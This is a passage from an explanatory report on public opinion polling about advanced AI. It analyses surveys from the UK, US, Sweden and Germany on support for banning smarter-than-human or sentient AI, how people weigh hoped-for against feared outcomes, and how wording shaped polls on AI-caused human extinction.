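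ControlAI also found 63% support for prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve, or repeatedly redesign itself to be more capable, and 75% support for prohibiting AI that could break out of the computer system its operators confine it to. The ban on AI that could break out was 15 points more popular than the one on smarter-than-human AI, even though a machine could break out without being especially clever. The dread theory would predict this, since it ties fear to a lack of control rather than to ability itself. However, ControlAI's summary omits the full questions, and a phrase like "break out" may be alarming in itself.

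According to BGR's *Brits want to ban 'smarter-than-human' AI* (2025), 16 British lawmakers issued a statement alongside the poll. They argued that "specialised AIs" boost growth and public services, while superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security. ControlAI's summary of the poll gives no figure for specialised AI, so it doesn't show whether the public agrees.

### American support for banning sentient and smarter-than-human AI

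The Sentience Institute, an American research group, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on three samples of US adults from online panels, balanced to match the census. The samples included 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in a supplementary survey between May and July 2023. The main survey focused on the moral treatment of AI, and the supplement focused on risks to humans.

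| Proposed ban | Main survey, 2023 | Supplement, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience in AI | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| AGI smarter than humans | Not asked | 62.9% |
| Data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | Not asked | 64.4% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 67.8% | 72.3% |

The same people answered the supplement's questions about sentient and smarter-than-human AI, so its figures for the two are more comparable than most. But support for banning sentient AI differed by 8 points between two surveys a few weeks apart, which is more than the supplement's gap between the two kinds of AI. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the 8-point difference might be due to the supplement's focus on risk, its later date or chance.

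All these percentages are probably somewhat inflated. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", a format that favours agreement. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) also calculated agreement only among people who had an opinion. If a tenth of the sample had none, for example, 62.9% would be about 57% of the whole sample.

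Wording can substantially affect poll results. In the Sentience Institute's supplement, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition, for a total of 108%. The effect was smaller for a six-month pause, where support fell from 69% to 66% when the question presented the critics' side.

The supplement did not define AGI or superintelligence, and the participants' forecasts suggest that many had their own definitions. The median participant expected AGI in two years but human-level AI in five, as if AGI were less advanced. The phrase "smarter than humans" probably influenced the answers about a ban more than the term "AGI" did.

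Support for banning sentient AI was already 57.7% in 2021. The median prediction from forecasters whom the researchers consulted before that survey was only 24.4%. Support rose to 61.5% in the main 2023 survey, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance after Anthis and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. There is firmer evidence that people felt more threatened. The share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and the share who thought it might harm future generations rose from 69.2% to 74.7%. Participants also attributed slightly more emotion to current AI, with the average rating rising from 34.3 to 36.8 out of 100. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys is an obvious possible cause of these changes, but data from only two points in time can't isolate its effect.

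Opinions about AI sentience and legal rights changed less. In the main 2023 survey, 18.8% thought some existing AI was sentient, 42.2% thought none was, and 39% weren't sure, much as in 2021. Support for giving sentient AI legal rights was 37.7%, compared with 37.2% in 2021. In the supplement, where the question omitted the word "sentient", support was 26.8%. The institute planned to keep repeating the survey, but the published comparison stops in 2023, before AI agents came into wide commercial use.

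### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll that asked the same 2,000 American adults about two levels of advanced AI. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed them online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute, which sponsored the poll, had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Respondents first read that expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that match skilled specialists at many kinds of work, from running research projects to drafting contracts. They later read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks".

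Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% of people polled thought expert-level AI should never be developed, and 30% thought the same of superhuman AI. The difference is smaller when the count includes people who would accept development only after confirmation that the technology can be made safe and controllable. On that wider measure, which the pollster called "not bought in", the shares were 56% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI.

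Most people who objected to superhuman AI also objected to expert-level AI. Only 18% of them, or about 12% of all adults, were neutral or favourable towards expert-level AI. Most Americans therefore did not draw their main distinction between AI that matches experts and AI that surpasses them. Support was also similar, at 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI, although the pollster's summary puts support for expert-level AI at just under one in ten.

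Respondents also rated possible benefits as reasons to develop each technology and possible risks as reasons not to. On average, 62% called a given risk of expert-level AI a good reason not to develop it, and 65% said the same for superhuman AI. For benefits, the average fell from 68% to 60%. Superhuman AI may have been less popular because its benefits were less attractive, rather than because its risks were more alarming, although the two lists of benefits differed. The list for expert-level AI included cures for diseases, which 83% considered a good reason to develop it, while the list for superhuman AI included an end to "disease, aging, and death", which 58% considered a good reason. Some people may not want to live forever. Competing with other countries was the one benefit on both lists, and the results for it were almost identical, at 60% and 59%.

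The 8-point difference may also reflect the more dramatic description of superhuman AI, as well as its greater ability. Both descriptions mentioned benefits and risks, but the first said critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI, while the second said they warned of "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. The second also said that many researchers expect a rapid transition from expert-level to superhuman AI, potentially within weeks.

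### How much depends on the alternative to a ban

Support for a ban on more powerful AI can depend heavily on the alternative offered. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

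If people answered consistently, at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban in the first pairing abandoned it when the alternative included standards. The AI Policy Institute interprets the first result as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a demand for prohibition. In its polling, support for banning local data centres fell less, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was data centres with guardrails instead of data centres with no AI-specific rules.

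Yet 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is compatible with choosing standards over a ban, because the proposed standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, which many voters may have considered enough.

The polls on banning advanced AI have similar headline figures, but their questions are quite different. The first row below comes from a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, as reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

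| Source | Choice or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer, US, 2023 | Regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence | 63% agree, 16% disagree |
| Anthis and colleagues, US, 2023 | Ban AGI that is smarter than humans | 63% of those with an opinion agree |
| ControlAI, UK, 2025 | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% support |
| Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI, or only once safe and controllable | 64% in total |
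| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% choose the ban |
| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% choose the ban |

The American figures suggest that fewer people are firmly opposed to superintelligence than the 60–64% in the first five rows. Their share may lie somewhere between the 21% who preferred a ban to standards and the 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed. The figures also suggest that a larger group would accept advanced AI if they thought it was under control. These bounds are rough because the first question concerned a temporary ban on anything more powerful than today's systems, and the second a permanent refusal of superhuman AI. All the polls also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which may have changed some minds.

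Pollsters can also change the answer by mentioning a drawback. The BGR columnist who covered the ControlAI poll objected that a British ban would be futile if other countries built the technology anyway. The AIMS statement about sentience specifies a global ban, so that objection doesn't apply to it. When Public First asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead, 39% chose the frontier and 43% chose responsible development.

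### Campaign sponsors

Campaign groups with obvious uses for the results paid for several of these polls. The Future of Life Institute released its poll alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the institute is a donor to its publisher, reports that the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The answer "only after it can be controlled and made safe" is fairly close to that position, so it was reasonable for the institute to count the people who chose it along with the 30% who said "never".

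The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have based this on the finding that only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". But the other 95% included people with no opinion and people who would let companies proceed through normal business processes.

Sponsorship doesn't seem to have caused the underlying wariness. YouGov's 2023 article mentions no campaign sponsor, and 60% of its respondents were uncomfortable with AI smarter than the average human. Public First's 21% also suggests little enthusiasm. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it was for somebody responsible, such as the government or a non-profit, to oversee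 AI systems that "rival or exceed human levels of capability" and check that they are safe. On a 10-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher, and 48% gave the maximum. However, few people would call safety monitoring unimportant, and without a matching question about ordinary AI, we can't tell how much the words about human capability affected the answers.

Sponsors probably have more influence over which questions a pollster asks than over how people answer a given one. A group that wants a ban has little reason to offer mandatory standards as an alternative, or to ask whether people would also ban AI that assesses welfare claims.

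### Why people would ban sentient AI

People are at least as willing to ban sentient AI as smarter-than-human AI, which is surprising because having feelings doesn't in itself make a machine more powerful. Perhaps many of them don't separate the two. Public First found that half of UK adults thought no AI could match human intelligence without feeling emotions. People who link the two may well picture a machine with feelings as smart, although that doesn't follow from this belief. The AIMS survey could have encouraged this, because its definition of "robots/AIs" included virtual copies of human brains.

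Compassion is another possible motive. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research that might create artificial experience, because it could cause new forms of suffering. AIMS participants showed some concern of this kind. In the 2023 surveys, 65% thought it wrong to damage sentient AIs physically without their consent, compared with 46% for AIs in general. People can want to protect sentient AIs and still prefer that nobody create them.

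But compassion for AIs is unlikely to be the main reason people support banning sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues combined support for banning sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids into a single index of caution. People who scored higher on it tended to be less concerned about how AIs are treated, the opposite of what we would expect if compassion were the main reason. Because the index combines three bans, a minority may still want to ban sentient AI to protect it.

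The Sentience Institute suggests several other explanations, including a general sense that all advanced AI is risky, a preference for keeping things as they are, and the threat to human distinctiveness described earlier. The threat to distinctiveness fits the results quite well. Hybrids and enhanced humans blur the line between people and machines most directly, and in the supplement they had the most support for a ban, followed by sentient AI and then smarter-than-human AGI. However, the top three are within 3 points of one another. Respondents who disliked anything futuristic, or who agreed with whatever statement they read, would also have raised support for every ban.

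None of the AIMS questions about bans specified how intelligent the sentient machine would be. A pollster could ask about a machine that feels pain but is no smarter than a mouse. If people support bans because they are concerned about human distinctiveness, many should still want to ban this machine. If they have been assuming that a sentient machine would also be powerful, most of the opposition should disappear.

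## Surveys that weigh hoped-for against feared outcomes

People who would ban superintelligence may still hope for something from it, but polls about bans don't measure this. Surveys that measure both hopes and fears usually find more fear. For example, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 40% of Americans considered generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text or images) very or extremely risky for society, while 22% considered it very or extremely beneficial.

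"Fear outweighs hope" is a natural summary of such figures, but it could mean three things. People might think that bad outcomes are likelier than good ones, or that they would be larger. Or they might give a bad outcome more weight than a good one that is just as likely and just as large, as loss aversion predicts. A rough formula keeps likelihood, size and weight apart:

overall judgement = (likelihood of the good × its size) − *w* × (likelihood of the bad × its size)

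The weight *w* is 1 for someone who weighs hopes and fears equally, and higher for someone who gives fears more weight. Suppose Anna thinks a disaster is twice as likely as an equally large benefit. Ben thinks the two are equally likely, but that the disaster would be twice as large. Carla thinks they are equally likely and equally large, but her *w* is 2. All three arrive at the same negative total, so a pollster who asks only for the total can't tell their views apart.

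### Likelihood

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked Swedes about six possible developments. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, first online and then by post, and 1,026 did so. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each development and, if so, estimated when.

The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group people with similar patterns of answers. They named the three groups optimists (47% of respondents), ambivalents (42%) and sceptics (11%). The table shows the share of the whole sample, and of each of the two larger groups, who expected each development.

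| Development | Everyone | Optimists | Ambivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 96.5% | 80.7% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 40.9% | 21.3% | 70.2% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 60.1% | 30.3% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 13.7% | 69.2% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% | 11.0% | 65.2% |
| Machines that do every type of job as well as people | 28.4% | Left out of the grouping | Left out of the grouping |

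Far more Swedes expected medical benefits than any other outcome, and they expected them soonest, within six to ten years. Apart from medicine, people expected the hoped-for and feared outcomes about equally often. Almost the same number expected better living standards as expected mass unemployment, and slightly fewer expected the other two feared outcomes.

These percentages show how many people expect an outcome, not how likely they think it is. If every Swede gave uncontrollable superintelligence a 30% chance, they could all reasonably answer that AI would not lead to it. The survey would then show nobody expecting it, even though most people would consider a 30% chance alarming.

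More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that match humans at every type of job, although a superintelligence should be harder to build. At least one respondent in twenty must have expected the first but not the second. They may have taken "every type of job" to include plumbing and nursing, which a dangerous computer wouldn't need to master. Or they may have pictured a film villain without considering which jobs it could do.

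The ambivalent group is some evidence that hope and fear can go together. Four-fifths of its members expected medical breakthroughs, and about two-thirds expected each of the three bad outcomes. But they were only half as likely as the optimists to expect living standards to rise, so their hopes were mostly confined to medicine. "Ambivalent" here also means expecting both good and bad developments, which does not require strong feelings in both directions. The number of groups is partly a matter of judgement, since one of the two standard criteria favoured four.

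In Sweden, people who rated their knowledge of AI as good were much more likely to be optimists than sceptics, but not significantly more likely to be optimists than ambivalents. People with some higher education, however, had 1.7 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents.

An older British survey allows a closer comparison because it pairs each fear with a matching hope. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested the four pairs of hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and other writing about intelligent machines. They surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel, weighted to represent the UK, and put the questions about AI to the 85% who had heard of it. Respondents saw all eight hopes and fears in random order, with no indication of which were meant as hopes.

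Respondents rated each story from 1 (unlikely to come true) to 10 (likely), and from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, "likely" and "excited" mean scores of 8 to 10, and "unlikely" and "concerned" mean scores of 1 to 3.

| Story | Gist of what respondents read | Had heard it | Likely / unlikely | Excited / concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease (hope) | Computers do more of our tasks, so daily life is easier | 53% | 48% / 5% | 29% / 13% |
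| Obsolescence (fear) | We rely too much on machines, which replace people in work and social life | 55% | 35% / 12% | 8% / 51% |
| Dominance (hope) | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 42% / 7% | 17% / 34% |
| Uprising (fear) | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% / 16% | 7% / 45% |
| Gratification (hope) | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 18% / 26% | 11% / 30% |
| Alienation (fear) | We come to prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 18% / 25% | 8% / 51% |
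| Immortality (hope) | AI transforms medicine so that we could live for ever | 19% | 19% / 28% | 25% / 21% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | AI changes our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 12% / 30% | 8% / 38% |

In three of the four pairs, more people thought the hope likely than the fear. The fourth pair, gratification and alienation, tied at 18%. Uprising, the story closest to superintelligence, had more believers than doubters, but people found it less likely than an easier life or better weapons. Between 20% and 23% of each age group expected an uprising to affect them personally within their lifetime.

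The largest set of scenarios comes from a German study that Philipp Brauner and four colleagues at RWTH Aachen University conducted in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. They showed 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements on four six-point scales: how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and its overall value, meaning how positive or negative it would be if it came true. The researchers converted the ratings to run from −100 to 100, with 0 as neutral.

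People did not generally rate the scenarios they disliked as more likely than the ones they liked. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only the public sample, reports practically no correlation (0.05) between a scenario's likelihood and its value. The two developments people most expected were self-driving cars (69), which they rated slightly positive, and misuse of AI by criminals (68), which they rated worse than anything else on the list.

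The public, though, rated catastrophes as more likely than the experts did. The public rated humans losing control of AI (18) about as likely as AI improving our health (20). The experts rated the same two outcomes at −24 and 69.

So the evidence from Sweden, Britain and Germany gives little reason to think that people generally consider bad outcomes more likely than good ones. Where their ratings differ, people mostly rate the hoped-for outcomes as more likely.

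### Size

Years before ChatGPT, Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could exist one day, and to say how positive or negative its overall effect on humanity would be in the long run. The research organisation GovAI published the survey's full questionnaire and results in *Appendix B*.

| Expected effect on humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5.4% |
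| On balance good | 21.3% |
| More or less neutral | 21.0% |
| On balance bad | 22.4% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 11.7% |
| Don't know | 18.3% |

About as many Americans expected a moderately good outcome as a moderately bad one, but more than twice as many expected an extremely bad outcome as an extremely good one. Zhang and Dafoe scored the answers from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), and the average among people with an opinion was −0.17. The two extreme answers account for about nine-tenths of the gap between that average and zero.

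Problems with the question make this apparent asymmetry in size hard to interpret. The worst answer mentions extinction, while the best answer has no equally vivid example, such as an end to disease. Mentioning extinction could have drawn people who had heard of the danger to that answer, or put off people who expected something terrible but survivable. Respondents also had to give an overall verdict, so someone who thought disaster unlikely but enormous could have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it likely but moderate. Finally, the scoring assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as "extremely good" is good, when how the two compare is much of what we want to know.

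AI experts leaned the other way when Zhang, Dafoe and three colleagues asked them a similar question in an earlier survey. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, the experts on average gave an extremely good outcome a 27% chance and an extremely bad one 9%. They could divide their probability among all the outcomes, whereas members of the public had to choose one, so the experts' 9% and the public's 12% aren't comparable, though the direction each group leaned is.

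Zhang and Dafoe's respondents tended to support developing the technology more if they expected better outcomes from it, with a correlation of 0.69. Overall, respondents supported high-level machine intelligence slightly less than AI in general, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

In the British survey, an average of 46% of respondents were concerned about each fearful story, while only about 21% were excited by each hopeful one. Ease and immortality were the only stories that excited more people than they worried. Even the perfect friend worried more people than it excited, although its description was entirely positive.

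Cave and colleagues suggest that people look past a question's framing to the situation it describes. An AI that meets your every desire might also replace your friends, whichever of the two the survey mentions. This fits the ambivalence account, but the survey can't confirm it, because it measured concern and excitement as opposite ends of a single scale. The average scores are also hard to reconcile with the percentages. The perfect friend averaged 6 out of 10, on the excited side, even though nearly three times as many people were concerned as excited. The percentages seem more reliable.

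The stories in each pair may not have been equally large. "Ease" is about AI helping with daily tasks, while "obsolescence" is about AI threatening people's jobs, relationships and social lives. Cave and colleagues admit that they meant obsolescence to be mainly about work, and that its wording overlapped with alienation by mistake. Someone with no bias could reasonably be more worried about losing all that than pleased about getting help with daily tasks.

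Respondents were asked to describe AI to a friend before they saw any of the eight stories. Of those who answered, 7.7% already expressed anxiety, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

The Wisconsin survey has the advantage of asking about risk and benefit separately, and it asked about three possible victims or beneficiaries.

| Generative AI is very or extremely... | Risky | Beneficial |
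|---|---|---|
| For society | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| For the average American | 32.0% | 18.6% |
| For respondents themselves | 23.0% | 21.1% |

The gap between perceived risk and benefit is 19 points for society but only 2 for people themselves. Perceived benefits are nearly the same in both cases, so Americans seem to think that they benefit about as much as anyone, while the risks mostly fall on others. They may be more pessimistic about their own lives when they have to choose, since 53% of Americans in another 2026 poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Respondents in the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey were judging systems that already exist, so the imbalance between perceived risk and benefit is not confined to superintelligence.

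### Weight

To find out how much risk and benefit count in people's overall judgement, Brauner and his colleagues used regression. This method estimates how much one rating differs, on average, between people who differ in a second rating but are alike in a third. They averaged each person's ratings across the scenarios that person had seen, then predicted average value from average risk and benefit. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, the preprint of August 2025, gives coefficients that amount to these two formulas on the scale from −100 to 100:

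Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Among members of the public who saw the same risk in AI, those who saw 10 points more benefit valued it about 7 points more. Ten more points of risk lowered the value by less than 4 points. Risk therefore had about half the weight of benefit for the public, and less than a third of the weight for the experts.

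The peer-reviewed version appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, a news report on that article, confirms that the experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks. She writes that risk lowered the public's judgement much more than the experts', but she gives no ratio for the public, so the figure of one half comes from the preprint.

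If it is right, it counts against loss aversion, and against the claim that fear dominates people's judgement by weighing more. Yet the public's average value was clearly negative, at −19.7. The formula shows how both can be true. The public's average ratings were 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit, which contribute as follows:

−3.6 − (0.361 × 34.7) + (0.703 × −5.2) = −3.6 − 12.5 − 3.7 = −19.8

Most of the negative total comes from risk because people perceived so much of it, even though it had a low weight. Using the experts' weights would hardly have changed the result, since putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives −20.1.

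The exact ratio is somewhat doubtful because the benefit scale, from "useless" to "useful", and the value scale, from "negative" to "positive", measure nearly the same thing. The public's answers on the two scales had a correlation of 0.87, and this overlap probably inflates the coefficient for benefit. If people judge risk and benefit by their overall feeling about AI, as the affect heuristic suggests, their value ratings may also shape their risk and benefit ratings, rather than the reverse. Consistent with this, the public's risk and benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.64, compared with a weaker −0.30 for the experts.

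The ratio also depends on whether the analysis compares people or scenarios. Comparing people shows whether those who see more risk in AI generally think less of it. How much a feared outcome counts is better measured by comparing scenarios, which shows whether the riskier ones get lower ratings. Across scenarios, the public's coefficients were −0.504 for risk and 0.710 for benefit, so risk had about 70% of the weight of benefit. The experts' were −0.483 and 0.795, so risk counted almost as much for them as for the public. However, only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their averages are noisy.

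Benefit had the larger coefficient in every version. This is some evidence that loss aversion doesn't explain how people judge AI, though a proper test would need gains and losses that people consider equal in size.

### Loss of control and ordinary uses

An average over 71 scenarios could hide any difference in how the public judges the most frightening ones. The table compares the public's ratings of four scenarios about advanced AI with its ratings of four about more ordinary uses.

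| "In 10 years, AI..." | Risk | Benefit | Value | Experts' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 | −50.8 |
| destroys humanity | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 | −80.8 |
| has its own consciousness | 51.0 | −15.1 | −37.1 | −22.6 |
| is more intelligent than humans | 49.0 | 4.8 | −22.3 | −3.9 |
| supervises our private life | 67.1 | −27.6 | −50.6 | −66.7 |
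| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 | −21.8 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 | 60.5 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 2.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 | 59.8 |

People rated losing control of AI far below having AI as a useful helper. But they disliked it no more than they disliked AI that decides whom to hire and fire, which some companies could build today. AI that is merely more intelligent than humans was rated much higher than either, and people saw a little benefit in it. They seem to object most to AI with power over them, whether or not it is advanced. They gave AI that "is always subordinate to us in working life" a mildly positive rating of 6.6.

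Petrova reports that the researchers found much the same division when they grouped the scenarios by their ratings. One cluster held supportive systems such as health monitors, and the other held autonomous, dominant systems that make political decisions or direct wars. Surveillance and hiring software are narrow AI, so this division does not match the one between narrow and advanced AI.

People also seem to give catastrophes no extra weight. The formula for comparing scenarios, using only their risk and benefit ratings, predicts a value of −44 for loss of control and −41 for the destruction of humanity. The actual values were −46 and −43. If people gave special weight to irreversible harm, they should have rated the destruction of humanity far below the prediction. The gap was larger for criminal misuse of AI, which was rated −66 against a prediction of −52.

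This is weak evidence, though, because the ratings for extinction can't be meant literally. Respondents had to assume that the development came true before they judged its value, and on average they rated the end of humanity as slightly less bad than AI supervising their private lives. They also rated it as less of a personal risk than AI in hiring. Some respondents presumably marked the risk as low because they thought extinction so unlikely, and others may not have taken the statement seriously or may have answered without reading it carefully. The researchers acknowledge that brief statements like these elicit quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements. Such reactions are good enough for comparing a medical assistant with a surveillance system, but they are a poor measure of how bad people think extinction would be.

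### Where AI researchers and the public differ

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that AI researchers and the British public differed more over AI's benefits than over its risks. In June and July 2024, they emailed almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, then analysed 4,260 responses and compared them with surveys of the British public from 2023. The finding counts against the idea that ordinary people are unusually prone to fear, because in that case they should differ from researchers mainly over the risks.

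Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought that AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when asked to pick negative effects from a list, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social interaction among the researchers.

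Even when the public and researchers agree on which harms matter most, they can disagree on how much those harms matter. In the same comparison, 28% of the public thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. The samples differ in more than expertise, since the researchers came from 92 countries and the public surveys were a year older. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part.

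Even so, the German study supports the same conclusion. On average, experts rated AI's benefit 20.5 points higher than the public did and its risk 15.4 points lower. Using the public's own weights, the difference in benefit corresponds to about 14 points of overall value, and the difference in risk to less than 6. The public saw more danger than the experts did, but the two groups differed mainly in how much good they thought AI would do.

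O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. In their own survey, only 3% of researchers mentioned existential risk when asked to name the one thing that most worried them, and 11% mentioned deliberate malicious use. Because the question asked only for their greatest worry, some of the other 97% may also have thought extinction possible.

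Only one of the three asymmetries, the one in size, has much support. People see larger risks than benefits in AI, and their most extreme expectations are more often bad than good. They don't generally think bad outcomes are more likely than good ones, and the German results suggest that benefits influence people's final judgement more than risks do. Even the support for the asymmetry in size is moderate, because no survey here measured size alone. A respondent who calls AI "very risky" may be thinking of how probable the harm is as well as how bad it would be.

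## Polls on AI and human extinction, 2016 to 2026

The German respondents who rated 71 scenarios gave the end of humanity such odd scores that it is hard to tell how seriously they took it. Other pollsters have asked about extinction directly, and the headline figures have roughly doubled in ten years, from 36% of the British public in 2016 to 73% of Americans in September 2026. Much of that rise may come from differences in the questions. When YouGov asked Americans nearly the same question in April 2023 and in spring 2026, the answers hardly changed.

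### Before ChatGPT

A British Science Association survey found that 36% of the public believed the development of AI threatens humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Robohub's writer complained that the association had not linked to the full survey. Without the exact question, we can't tell whether the 36% thought extinction was likely or only possible.

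*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts kept updating until January 2024, includes a 2017 poll by the polling firm Morning Consult. In that poll, 50% of respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 31% disagreed. But when the research organisation Rethink Priorities had Americans pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list in 2023, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. Fear of AI is unlikely to have collapsed in the years when ChatGPT appeared. Many people in 2017 probably agreed with a dramatic statement without comparing AI with anything else.

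### What wording did to the answers in 2023

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults on Prolific, an online pool of paid participants, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to match the US adult population. YouGov had just reported that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, but Rethink Priorities thought "concerned" was ambiguous. A respondent might mean that extinction was probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that thinking about it made them anxious. The researchers therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately, and specified a time frame in the likelihood question.

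Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely". In an earlier YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% of respondents called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities suggests that some of them may have been thinking of the very distant future. Its own scale also included "only slightly likely", which let respondents express doubt without ruling extinction out.

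People might also hide their opinion for fear of seeming unhinged or naive. To check, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, both above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some respondents may have understated their own belief, but they could equally have overestimated other people's alarm.

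The table sets these results beside others that AI Impacts collected, all from American polls in the first seven months of 2023.

| Question | Pollster and month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that advanced AI causes extinction within 100 years | Public First, March | Median answer 1% |
| Probability that AI leads to extinction by 2100 | Rethink Priorities, June | Median answer 15% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April | 9% |
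| The same within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April | 22% |
| Extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, no time limit | YouGov, April | 44% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | YouGov, April | 46% |
| Worried about AI as an existential threat | Monmouth University, January | 55% |
| AI's uncontrollable effects could risk humankind's future | Reuters/Ipsos, May | 61% |
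| At least somewhat concerned about a threat to the human race's existence | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July | 76% |

Public opinion can't have moved nearly this much in seven months. YouGov did the fieldwork for both the 46% and the 76%, and the answer options probably explain a good part of the gap. The April poll offered two levels of concern and two of unconcern. The July poll offered three levels of concern (extremely, very and somewhat) and one of unconcern (not concerned at all), so people who were only slightly worried had to choose "somewhat" or say they weren't concerned at all.

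Even the two numerical estimates are far apart, and the lower one covers the longer period. Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest, and a list with several tiny numbers probably encourages people to pick one. The June survey may have encouraged higher estimates, because it also asked about a statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and 59% agreed.

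### Believing in the danger without worrying about it

Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, while fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Because the question covered every kind of harm, daily worry about extinction can't have been more common.

Many people who weren't worried about extinction still thought it quite possible. In the June survey, half of respondents put the probability of extinction at 15% or more, yet 68% worried little or not at all. At least 18% of respondents (50 + 68 − 100) must therefore have held both views.

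This is consistent. Someone in San Francisco can believe that a big earthquake will probably strike within thirty years and go weeks without thinking about it, because on most days she has no reason to act on it. Extinction from AI also seemed distant to many who believed in it, since more than twice as many people thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10.

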